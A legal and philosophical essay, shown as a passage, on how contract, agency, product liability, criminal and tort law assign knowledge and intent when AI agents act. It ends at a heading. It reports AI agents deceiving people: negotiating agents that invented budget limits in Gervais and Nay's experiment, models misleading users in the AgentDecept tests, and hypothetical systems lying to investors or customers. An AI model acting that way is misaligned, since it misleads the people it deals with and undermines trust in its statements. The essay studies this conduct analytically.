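The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products.

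Users may expect more or less from a product than they are entitled to. A user who thinks her chatbot loves her isn't entitled to one that does, and a company can't lower the standard because its users have got used to bad advice. Courts must consider how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, the needs of the group it is meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A chatbot's first-person speech and expressions of affection could therefore count as part of its presentation, and a lonely user's reliance on them could count as foreseeable use.

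The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so neither the customer without a kettle nor Moffatt could have used it. A user made ill by a companion chatbot could use it if she proved that the product was defective and had caused her illness. National courts will have to decide how much safety she was entitled to expect from a chatbot whose messages described it as her friend.

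## How contract and agency law bind people without finding a machine's mind

The customer who ordered the kettle has lost only money, so product liability law can't help her. Her obvious claim is that the shop agreed to sell her a kettle and never delivered it. She has to show that the shop agreed, even though the owner was asleep when the order came in and a program wrote the reply. Courts can still find an agreement, because long before shops used software, they had largely stopped looking for agreement in people's private thoughts.

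### The farm sold on a restaurant check

Under the objective theory of contract, agreement depends on what words and conduct reasonably convey, not on private intentions. The standard American illustration is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), decided by the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia. On the Saturday night before Christmas 1952, W. O. Lucy took a bottle of whiskey into A. H. Zehmer's restaurant and bet that Zehmer wouldn't take $50,000 for his farm. They drank and argued about it for about forty minutes. Zehmer then wrote on the back of a restaurant check that he agreed to sell. When Lucy pointed out that Mrs Zehmer would have to sign too, Zehmer rewrote it with "We" in place of "I", and both Zehmers signed. The next day Lucy arranged for his brother to put up half the money, and on Monday he hired a lawyer to check the title.

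Zehmer refused to go through with the sale. He testified that he had been "high as a Georgia pine", that he had only wanted Lucy to admit he didn't have the money, and that he had told his wife it was a joke. The trial court dismissed Lucy's claim, but the appeal judges ordered the sale. They doubted that Zehmer had been joking, given the redrafting and the clause about title, but held that a joke would still have bound him because Lucy took the deal seriously and Zehmer's words and conduct gave him good reason to. The remark to Mrs Zehmer didn't change the result, because the Zehmers had made sure that Lucy couldn't hear it. Zehmer's private meaning would have mattered only if Lucy had known about it.

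The same reasoning covers the kettle. The shop opened a chat window, let the agent take orders and accepted payment. A reasonable customer who reads "Yes, it's in stock" and then receives an order confirmation will think the shop has agreed to sell her a kettle. It doesn't matter whether the agent believed the shelf was empty, trusted an outdated product page or was playing the part of a salesman. A shop that pleaded role-play would be in much the same position as Zehmer. If a similar kettle costs $12 more elsewhere, the customer can usually claim the $12.

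The theory also protects the shop. Many online shops state that they accept an order only when they dispatch the goods. A customer with fair notice of that term can't reasonably read a confirmation email as a final agreement. Someone who types "you must accept every offer" into the chat, offers $1 and gets a yes can't reasonably read that yes as a final agreement either.

One reason Gervais and Nay give for the objective theory is that nobody has access to another person's intentions, so commerce needs a public test. This reason seems weaker for software, since researchers can read a model's activations and might one day produce a reliable record of what an agent believed. But the customer couldn't have consulted such a record before she ordered. She relied on what the shop showed her, which is a good reason for the rule no matter how well researchers can read the agent's internals.

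### Statutes for contracts that nobody reads

Legislators have written the same approach into rules for automated trade. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for US states, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about it at the time. Under the Act, an electronic message is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' comments treat the program as a tool of whoever uses it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, report that 49 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands have adopted the Act. New York has its own statute.

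The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), also sets rules for attributing automated actions. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. If they haven't, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the Model Law in December 2024, but a model law has no force until a country enacts it, and it isn't clear that any country has. The Model Law supplements earlier UNCITRAL texts on electronic commerce, which more than a hundred jurisdictions have enacted (UN Information Service, 2024).

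The two sets of rules differ more when a program does something its user didn't expect. Suppose the shop's agent offers a $40 kettle for 40 cents. The US Act's rule for errors mainly protects individuals who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. A customer who types 11 instead of 1, and gets no chance to correct it, can undo the order if she reports the error promptly and hasn't benefited from the order. The shop can't use this rule to undo its own program's mistakes and has to rely on the general law of mistake.

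Under the Model Law, the 40-cent offer is also the shop's, and under Article 7 the shop can't deny this solely because the outcome was unexpected. But Article 8 stops the customer from relying on the offer if the shop couldn't reasonably have expected it and she knew, or should have known, that the shop didn't expect it. She probably should have known at 40 cents, but at $34 she could reasonably have assumed there was a sale. She would have no similar reason to suspect the false "in stock" message. The shop would also struggle to show that it couldn't have expected the message, because anyone who uses a language model to deal with customers can expect some false statements.

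Neither set of rules requires a court to decide what the AI agent believed. Under Article 8, the court instead considers what the customer and the shop each realised or should have realised.

### Authority and imputation

Agency law is the older body of rules for people who act through others. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. A human clerk employed by the shop owner, for example, would be the owner's agent.

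1. The clerk has actual authority to do whatever she reasonably believes the owner wants, judging by what the owner has told her or shown her. If he has told her to raise sales but never to sell below cost, she has no actual authority to sell a $40 kettle for $10.
2. She may still have apparent authority. A customer who finds her behind the till will reasonably believe that she can set the price of a kettle, and the owner caused that belief by putting her there. The sale then binds the shop. The customer couldn't reasonably believe that the clerk may sell the shop's delivery van.
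3. Even if she had neither kind of authority, the owner can ratify the sale. If he learns what happened and decides to keep the money, he has to accept the rest of the bargain.
4. Imputation is a rule that treats one party's knowledge or intent as another's. If the clerk has seen that the shelf is empty, and stock is part of her job, the law generally treats the shop as knowing it too. An exception applies when she is working against the shop, for example by stealing kettles.

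Software doesn't fit the law of agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, describes agency as a relationship between persons who both consent to it, and treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An agent owes loyalty to the principal, the person she acts for, and a customer can often sue an agent who claimed authority she didn't have. A program can't consent to anything. It also has no money to pay a judgment, so if a shop could disown its program's promises, the customer would have nobody else to sue.

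Gervais and Nay propose to keep most of agency doctrine and treat AI systems as "non-personal agents", whose conduct the law attributes to the people who deploy them. Apparent authority is easy to apply to these systems because it depends on what the owner did and what the customer reasonably believed. Actual authority is harder because it depends on the agent's own reasonable belief. A court can instead ask what a reasonable person would have taken the owner's instructions to permit. Under that test, an instruction to "raise sales" gives the program wide authority, and the owner bears the risk of how the program uses it.

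An experiment by Gervais and Nay suggests that the risk is considerable. They had two AI agents negotiate a software licence 100 times, with one told to minimise cost and the other to maximise revenue. Every session ended in an agreement, and the agents made up budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Under ordinary agency law, a principal is generally liable for misrepresentations an agent makes within the scope of the agent's authority. The experiment shows that such tactics can arise unprompted but not how common they are, because Gervais and Nay don't report how often the agents used them and left the design and running of the experiment largely to another AI system.

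Treating a shop's kettle-selling chatbot as a tool should usually give the same result as treating it as an agent, because the objective theory of contract asks what a reasonable customer would think. If the chatbot agreed to sell the shop's van, no reasonable customer would think the shop was really selling it that way. The two approaches could still differ in theory, since everything a tool does might seem to be the shop's own act, even the sale of the van, whereas the shop could object that an agent had exceeded its authority.

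The missing mind causes trouble for imputation. A court can impute the clerk's knowledge to the shop because the clerk knows things, but if a program knows nothing, there is nothing to impute. Often the court can rely on a record or message instead. The inventory record that shows zero belongs to the shop, so a court can treat it as the shop's own information. Or suppose the customer tells the agent that she needs the kettle by Friday because her café opens on Saturday. How much she can claim for a late delivery may depend on whether the shop had reason to know this, and a court could treat her message as delivered to the shop, like a letter. These substitutes work for facts that somebody sent or recorded, but not for a conclusion that the program reached by itself.

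These rules also require a principal. Shruti Rajagopalan, whose paper's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, argues that agency law and four other liability doctrines fail when nobody can identify who built or deployed an AI agent. Making the agent a legal person wouldn't help, because it would have no assets and no human representative. She proposes registration, proof of financial responsibility and a power to suspend agents, borrowing from the rules for ships and aircraft. The shop's customer doesn't have this problem, because she knows whose website she used.

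### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Avoiding the question of a machine's mind was harder in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), because the outcome depended partly on what somebody knew about trades between computers. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software.

1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program it used to place its own orders. The program could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges and stopped placing new orders. It had been responsible for about 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied.
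2. By 19 April, very few orders were left. From these, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ethereum might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price available.
3. B2C2's software was also short of prices to work from, so it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin that its director, Maxime Boonen, had written into the code. The market price of one Ethereum was about 0.04 bitcoin.

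B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades for Ethereum worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known about it, or should have.

This defence is a narrow exception to the objective theory. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case of 1871 that the judges discussed, a racehorse trainer bought new oats thinking they were old. A seller can enforce such a sale even if he knows the buyer is wrong about the oats, but not if he knows the buyer thinks the seller is promising old oats. A court may therefore have to decide what the seller believed about the buyer's understanding of the promise, which is hard to establish for a person and harder for a program. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side actually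 knew of the other's mistake about a term. If one side only should have known of the mistake, and behaved unconscionably, a court can set the contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules.

### The programmer's mind or the reasonable trader's

Four of the five judges rejected Quoine's defence. They readily found that the trades were contracts, even though nobody had known they would take place. They drew on an earlier English ruling that compared automated contracting to a car park's ticket machine, whose owner makes an offer by having it ready to take money. They also held that the buyers hadn't been mistaken about a term. The software had set the prices as its programmers intended, and the buyers had only assumed that the exchange would work properly.

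In case that was wrong, the majority also considered what B2C2 knew. Its software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so they examined the state of mind of the person who had decided what the output would be. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. They considered the whole period from when he wrote the code until the trades took place, so the test also covered a programmer who discovered a mistake after writing the code and let the software keep running.

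Boonen passed this test. He had lowered the fallback price from 50 bitcoin to 10 and included it mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely but hadn't considered in detail how one might happen. The morning after the trades, he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority held that the email came too late to show what he had known beforehand, and that someone who had planned to exploit a breakdown would be unlikely to report it.

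Lord Mance, dissenting, thought the email showed what any reasonable trader would have concluded at once. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he would have asked what such a trader, knowing the circumstances, would have thought of the trades. Since the only plausible explanation was a major error, he would have let Quoine cancel the trades under equity. He objected that the majority's approach left out the state of the market at the time, which is normally central to deciding whether somebody recognised a mistake.

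Quoine had proposed a similar test, which was to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal. The majority called this "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to trade through software and hadn't agreed to a final chance to review each trade. That is a good argument for certainty. B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, and cancelling automated trades could get complicated if later buyers had to return what they bought. Mance answered that courts could refuse to cancel a trade when innocent third parties would suffer, and that nobody had raised such an objection here.

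### When nobody wrote the rule

The majority limited their method to deterministic software. The trial judge had already said that the law would need to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Commenting on the trial ruling, the law firm Kingsley Napley said the case could have been much harder if the software had set its own price limits.

Determinism doesn't seem quite the right test. A language model that always picks the likeliest next word would, in principle, give the same answer to the same input, but nobody would have chosen that answer in advance. It made sense to ask Boonen why he chose the number 10, but nobody chose the words "in stock" for the shop's agent. Its developer had probably never heard of the shop, and the owner only told the agent to raise sales.

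Suppose a reseller tells her AI agent to buy kettles cheaply and goes to bed. The agent finds the shop's 40-cent offer, writes in its reasoning that the price must be an error, and orders 500 kettles before the shop can correct it. She pays $200 for kettles that the shop sells for $20,000. If she had told the agent to hunt for pricing errors, the majority's method would treat her as knowing about the mistake, because she set the agent up to exploit mistakes. It would probably do the same if she had noticed several such purchases and left the agent running, since the majority included the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm". But if neither she nor the developer knew about it, no human had the knowledge that the test requires. The majority quoted two academics who warned that people could escape the law of mistake entirely by trading through software. Looking to the programmer's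 knowledge addresses that concern for B2C2's software, but not for the reseller's agent.

A court could fill the gap by imputing the agent's knowledge to the reseller, as if the agent were a human buyer. It would then have to decide whether the agent really knew that the price was an error, and the sentence in the agent's reasoning might not reflect why it placed the order. Mance's approach avoids this question because any reasonable buyer would see that 40 cents was a mistake, so the shop could cancel the sale whatever the agent believed. Article 8 of the Model Law might lead to the same result if a court held that the reseller should have known the information available to her agent.

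I think Mance's approach is the better one for learned models, though it works only for glaring errors. If the agent had paid $28 for each kettle, a reasonable buyer might have suspected a mistake or a clearance sale, and what the agent had worked out would matter again. Clear terms could prevent some of these disputes. Quoine had posted a notice that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that it hadn't given users enough notice to make this part of the contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out standard terms for businesses that contract through automated systems, though the European Law Institute had not approved the draft when it was circulated in May 2026.

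### Fraud and good faith

Somebody's state of mind also matters in fraud, as it does in known mistake. If the customer just wants to cancel her purchase, it is often enough that "in stock" was false and mattered to her decision. If she sues for fraud, perhaps to get punitive damages, she generally has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. With a human clerk, she could prove that the clerk had seen the empty shelf and hold the shop responsible for the lie. But the AI agent sent its "in stock" message when the inventory record showed zero, and no person ever compared the two. Her best hope may be to show that the owner knew the agent misstated the stock and left it running.

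The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most sales of goods in the United States, imposes a duty of good faith, defined as honesty in fact and reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. Courts can judge fair dealing by the habits of the trade, but honesty depends on somebody's actual reasons. Suppose the shop's contract with its supplier lets it return any kettles it isn't satisfied with, and the agent returns 200 of them a day after the market price has fallen by 30%. If the kettles are flawless, a court can infer that the claimed dissatisfaction was a pretext without taking any view of the agent's mind. If some have small scratches, the shop may have returned them because of the scratches or because of the price. The owner can't say which, because he didn't make the decision. The court must then either work out why the agent returned them or require the shop to justify the return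 on grounds that a person can defend.

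## How criminal and tort law supply intent and knowledge

The customer who never got her kettle could win a contract claim without proving anyone's state of mind, but a prosecutor charging the shop with fraud would need that proof. Most serious crimes require mens rea, a mental state such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness, and so do some torts, the civil wrongs for which people can claim damages. An AI agent can't be a defendant because it isn't a legal person, so the prosecutor would have to show that a human or a company had the required mental state.

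### Four levels of fault

The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal laws, ranks mental states by how blameworthy they are. If the shop's agent regularly tells customers that sold-out goods are in stock, the owner could be at fault in any of four ways.

1. Purpose: he wants the agent to mislead them.
2. Knowledge: he has no wish to mislead them but is practically certain that the agent will.
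3. Recklessness: he is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the agent will mislead them, and leaves it running anyway.
4. Negligence: he is unaware of that risk but should have noticed it.

Recklessness requires the defendant to have been aware of the risk, whereas negligence depends on what a reasonable person in the same position would have noticed. Negligence is the usual standard for accidental harm in tort but is seldom enough for a serious crime.

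Tort law also has a broad notion of intent. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a garden chair just as a woman was about to sit on it, and she broke her hip. The Supreme Court of Washington held that he acted with intent if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, even if he didn't want to hurt her.

Jurors can't observe a defendant's thoughts, so they infer them from what the defendant did. Joseph Morissette collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force range, flattened them and sold them for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, but the trial judge refused to treat this as a defence. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the jury should have decided what he intended. It could have considered that he took the casings openly, in daylight. Gervais and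 Nay say courts also treat repeated conduct, and conduct that adapts to obstacles, as evidence of purpose.

Courts can treat people as knowing a fact that they deliberately avoided confirming. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court treated this wilful blindness as knowledge because the company believed that a patent probably existed and deliberately avoided learning of it. Merely failing to check would not have been enough.

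Gervais and Nay describe legal intent as something that courts infer, impute and sometimes invent. Jurors who infer that Morissette meant to steal could be wrong about what he intended. But when a court imputes a clerk's knowledge to her employer, it applies a rule, so no evidence about the employer's own thoughts would refute the imputation.

### How a company knows something

American courts have held companies criminally liable for their employees' crimes since *New York Central v. United States* (1909). If an employee commits a crime within the scope of her job and at least partly to benefit the company, courts can treat her act and her intent as the company's.

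What a company knows is harder to determine when no single employee knows enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury to add up what all the employees knew. A federal appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide their knowledge among departments and shouldn't escape liability by doing so.

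Other courts have refused to pool knowledge in this way. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another federal appeals court rejected pooling for claims that a company had knowingly defrauded the government. It objected that a company could then be liable for knowing fraud because people who had never spoken to each other each knew some innocent fact.

Pooling employees' knowledge may be more defensible for deciding which facts a company had than for deciding whether it was dishonest. Suppose a shop's buyer knows that the kettles have sold out, and its web manager knows that the shop's AI agent tells everyone they are in stock. If the owner keeps the two apart so that nobody notices, pooling their knowledge seems fair. If they just haven't spoken yet, the shop has been careless, but it is odd to say it knowingly committed fraud.

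Combining what individual employees knew wouldn't help much when only an AI agent has handled both the inventory reading and the message. If no employee saw either one, there is no employee knowledge of them to combine.

English law has traditionally been stricter about whose state of mind counts as the company's. Under *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a company generally has a guilty mind only if somebody who represents its "directing mind and will" has one, and the manager of a single supermarket didn't qualify. Since 2023, companies have also been liable for certain economic crimes that a senior manager commits within the scope of their authority, though this rule, like the older one, requires a human to be guilty.

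### False statements that nobody checked

In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives a hypothetical example of where this can leave a gap. A company puts an AI system in charge of all its communications with investors. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign agreements if it makes false statements about the company's products, so it makes them. No human checks the messages before they go out.

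Under the Financial Services Act 2012, it is a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement to induce someone to enter certain agreements. The system can't commit this crime. The company probably didn't know about the statements, because none of its employees did. To show recklessness, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company was aware the system might make false statements and unreasonably took that risk. The company could reply that it had tested the system and thought the risk remote. If that argument succeeds, nobody has committed the crime, even though the investors received what look like deliberate lies.

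Newer offences don't obviously close the gap. A company can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud by an employee or another associated person. But an AI system isn't a person and can't commit fraud in the legal sense, so the company may have had no fraud to prevent.

The Law Commission doesn't conclude that the law needs to change. It points out that much of the harm people cause is not criminal, and cites the academic Mark Dsouza, who thinks criminal law can cope with AI for now. Companies should also find it harder to plead ignorance as evidence about these systems accumulates. A company that had read the results of AgentDecept, in which several leading models misled their users in more than a tenth of test runs, would struggle to claim it had never considered the risk. This gives companies a reason not to read such results. The doctrine of wilful blindness would apply to a company that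 suspected the truth and deliberately avoided learning it, but not to one that was merely incurious.

Civil claims are easier because negligence doesn't require a guilty mind. In another of the Law Commission's examples, a domestic robot injures an infant, and nobody can tell whether it mistook the child for rubbish or worked out that the house would stay cleaner without the child. The family wouldn't need to know which to claim in negligence. A robot moving around a home might foreseeably hurt a child, so the makers' liability would depend largely on whether they took reasonable precautions. If they did, the family might recover nothing in negligence.

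### Risky agents without intentions

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that courts should stop looking for intent when an AI program causes harm. The paper assumes that current programs don't have intentions as humans do, so a law that requires intent might leave the people who use these programs immune from liability.

Ayres and Balkin think the best justification for considering a person's actual state of mind in law is human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that someone accused of making threats had some awareness of how others might take the words. Otherwise, people might keep quiet for fear of breaking the law by accident. A program has no such freedom to protect and won't censor itself out of fear, so they see no reason to give it the same protection.

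They propose two replacements. One is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The other is to hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care. If the program does a job that carries a higher duty, such as managing a client's money, its operator should owe that duty. In general, nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human worker with software.

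The presumption of intent doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes. A customer who reads "in stock" will foreseeably believe it, so the shop's agent would count as intending her false belief even if it had copied the words from an outdated page. Ayres and Balkin could accept this because they are deciding who should pay, not what the agent was trying to do. But criminal courts don't allow such a presumption against people. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes that people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts.

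The appeal to freedom is also incomplete. Lawsuits may not deter a program, but they do deter its developer, who might stop the program from discussing public figures at all. Ayres and Balkin consider the public's interest in hearing what AI programs produce, but answer that courts don't excuse a malicious speaker just because people want to listen. That answer doesn't address the true statements that a nervous developer would suppress along with the false ones. Their proposal is most attractive for deciding compensation. If prosecutors could use it too, a company could be convicted of an intentional crime for being careless, even though the people in that company, unlike the program, have freedom to lose.

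### Walters v. OpenAI

Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to look for malice in a language model. They compare the model to a defective product and would ask whether its designers took reasonable care to prevent defamatory errors.

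*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) tested a defamation claim over ChatGPT's output. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT described the suit as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The journalist soon established that the accusation was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

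A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings, and that Walters had suffered no damage. It also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters was a public figure, and he had no evidence that anybody at OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew could make false statements. The court replied that holding OpenAI liable on that basis would be liability without fault, and that he hadn't shown what more a reasonable company would have done.

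Throughout, the court looked for fault in the company. A reporter who made up the embezzlement would almost certainly have acted with malice, because she would have known she was making it up. Nobody at OpenAI saw ChatGPT's statement before the journalist did. If malice requires a person who doubted that particular statement, a developer will hardly ever act with malice the first time its model defames someone. It could do so later, for instance if the victim complained and the developer knowingly let the model repeat the claim.

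Ayres and Balkin's standard would have removed the need to prove malice, but Walters would probably still have lost, because he also failed to prove negligence. Under an objective standard, claimants don't have to argue about states of mind, but they do have to argue about engineering, which usually requires an expert.

### Treating a program's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay accept that AI systems have no minds in the ordinary sense, but want courts to treat some of the systems' conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. The same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law. Gervais and Nay list five factors for courts to consider. The last column of the table is an assessment of whether each factor would help an auditor who wants to know what the system is trying to achieve.

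| Factor | What counts in favour of intent | Evidence of the system's aims? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | It chooses methods that nobody specified | Yes |
| Goal persistence | It adapts to obstacles and keeps the same goal | Yes |
| Inducement of reliance | Its design leads people to trust it | Very little |
| Opacity | Nobody can reconstruct why it acted as it did | No |
| Deployment context | It works in a risky field or with vulnerable people | No |

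Gervais and Nay ran two experiments that bear mainly on the first two factors. In one, an AI agent had to build a small web server with a login system while the researchers introduced obstacles, such as missing software, blocked files and settings that became corrupted partway through. They ran 50 trials, randomizing the order of the obstacles and varying their severity. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never substituted a different goal, and it hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It succeeded more often when all the obstacles were active than when they were mild. Gervais and Nay think this was because the agent then abandoned its broken tools and started again, for instance in another programming language.

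In the other experiment, the software-licence negotiation, the agents had no template to follow. They usually settled in fewer than half the available rounds, agreed to terms that appeared in neither side's instructions, and sometimes made temporary concessions to secure a deal. They also made up budget limits, which Gervais and Nay call strategic misrepresentation.

The results are good evidence that such agents can pursue a goal flexibly rather than just follow a script, but weaker evidence that they intend to deceive. Nobody varied what the other negotiator knew, as Shkolnikov varied what the manager knew in his insider-trading experiment, so the agents may have been imitating how people haggle without aiming to create a false belief. The server experiment had no comparison with people or simpler programs, and Gervais and Nay don't give the success rates. Zero changes of goal in 50 trials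 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that these were controlled tests of a few behaviours, and the AI system that ran them also did the preliminary evaluation.

### A standard of belief or a rule of liability

The factors in Gervais and Nay's proposal make more sense as a rule about who should pay than as an interest-relative standard for attributing mental states. The proposal can look like such a standard because whether the conduct counts as intentional depends on the legal purpose, and because they cite Dennett's intentional stance.

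Suppose the same agent, with the same instructions to raise sales, works first in the kettle shop and then in a pharmacy. In both places it tells a customer that a sold-out item is in stock. The deployment factor makes its conduct in the pharmacy more likely to count as intentional, although it is doing the same thing for the same reasons. The greater danger is a good reason to make the pharmacy pay damages more readily, but it isn't evidence that the agent meant to mislead anyone.

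Opacity is even harder to fit into a theory of belief. An interpreter who can't explain a system's behaviour should be less sure what the system intended. Gervais and Nay treat the same ignorance as a reason to consider its conduct intentional, because otherwise a company could escape liability by using a system that nobody understands. This is a sensible way to allocate the burden of proof. Curry's second version of interpretationism, which judges an attribution by the purpose it serves, might be stretched to cover it, but then saying that the agent intended something would mean little more than that its owner should be liable.

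Gervais and Nay write that the factors don't establish intent "metaphysically" and only justify attributing it for legal purposes. They also insist that responsibility stays with human beings. In criminal law, where a finding of intent carries moral blame, they don't want courts to attribute a guilty mind to an AI system. They would instead look for recklessness in the people who deployed it, or create new offences of exposing others to unjustifiable risks.

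Mental language can still mislead when it expresses a rule of liability. If a newspaper reports "Court finds AI agent intended to deceive", most readers will think the judge discovered something about the agent. Safety researchers might even add the case to their examples of strategic deception. It is also hard to predict how a court would apply the rule, because Gervais and Nay don't say how much each factor weighs. The kettle shop's agent scores high on autonomy and low on danger, so a judge could rule either way. A statute could instead make a business liable for its agent's false statements as if an employee had made them knowingly. That would protect the customer as well, without anyone having to claim to know the agent's mental state.

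### The Taskforce's answer for England

Part of Gervais and Nay's proposal relies on the American rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. England has a similar rule, called vicarious liability, but it may not extend to software. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts, published its final statement on AI harms in July 2026. Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Final Legal Statement On Liability For AI Harms* reports the taskforce's view that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system isn't a legal person. An employer can still be liable if an employee uses AI wrongfully.

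The Taskforce expects contract and negligence to settle most disputes, with false statements treated separately. According to Mondaq's *AI Liability*, a company may be liable for a chatbot's negligent or even fraudulent misstatement if the chatbot made it on the company's behalf or the company adopted it. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers risk being sued for failing to use AI* (2026) reports that the Taskforce thinks liability is likely when a business presents a chatbot as speaking for it, though no English court has yet decided such a case.

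Even if a court treats the chatbot's words as the company's own, it still has to decide who was dishonest, because a claim for deceit in both English and American law depends on what the speaker knew or believed. When no employee has seen the statement, the customer will usually do better to claim negligence, which requires her to show only that the company was careless.

What counts as careless may change as AI improves. The Taskforce suggests, for instance, that a financial auditor could be negligent for not using AI to search for anomalies in more transactions than people could check. By the same reasoning, a company whose AI agent writes to thousands of investors might be negligent for not having a second program check the messages.

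The statement isn't binding and covers only private law, so it doesn't address the Law Commission's criminal example. Its positive view of existing law is also open to dispute. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, called the law patchy and confused in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and warned that some people harmed by AI would get no redress. The committee also objected that developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to prevent the harm.

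### Legal duties for the agent itself

All these approaches place the legal duty on a person or a company. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents should have legal duties of their own. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for whoever they serve, and want developers to build agents that refuse. They think the law can impose duties on an agent without making it a person with rights.

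Giving AI systems only duties differs from giving them full legal personality, which the Law Commission discusses but does not endorse. A legal person can own property and appear in court, so an AI system with that status could in principle pay for the harm it caused, but developers might use the status to avoid liability themselves. An agent that has only duties can't compensate anybody. Its duties would mainly give developers a standard to design for and let courts say that the agent had done wrong. Gervais and Nay object to blaming a system that can't be shamed or deterred, but their objection has less force against duties that developers enforce through training and testing.

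The proposal makes the agent's mental states relevant again. Fraud requires knowledge, or something close to it, so a developer who wants an agent to obey the law against fraud has to decide what counts as the agent knowing that a statement is false. The developer could avoid this with an objective duty, such as never contradicting the latest inventory reading. But if the inventory tool broke and showed no kettles in stock while the agent could see some on the warehouse camera, that rule would require the agent to tell the customer something false.

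## Whether belief and knowledge should be redefined for AI systems

Everyday English doesn't settle what it takes for an AI agent to know that a statement is false, because people have mostly used "know" and "believe" for humans and animals. A developer who needs a definition can broaden or narrow the meanings of these words, or choose different ones. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering, which means assessing and revising concepts by how well they do what people use them for.

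Haslanger's *How Not to Change the Subject* (2020) distinguishes two ways of improving a concept. In epistemic amelioration, people come to understand the same thing better, as when they learn that poverty takes different forms at different ages and in different places. In semantic amelioration, they change what the word refers to. "Lunch" once meant a light meal at any time, and the narrower meaning makes it easier to arrange to meet. The legal meaning of "marriage" changed, for moral reasons, to include same-sex couples.

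Research on language models could improve the concept of belief either by showing how beliefs work or by changing which states count as beliefs. If an experiment shows that a model's record of a fact affects only some of its outputs, researchers have learned something about how beliefs might work. If they decide that a state can be a belief even though the system loses it when the conversation ends, they may have changed the concept. It is hard to be sure, because the everyday concept may always have covered such states, even if no one had needed to apply it to one.

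### The charge of changing the subject

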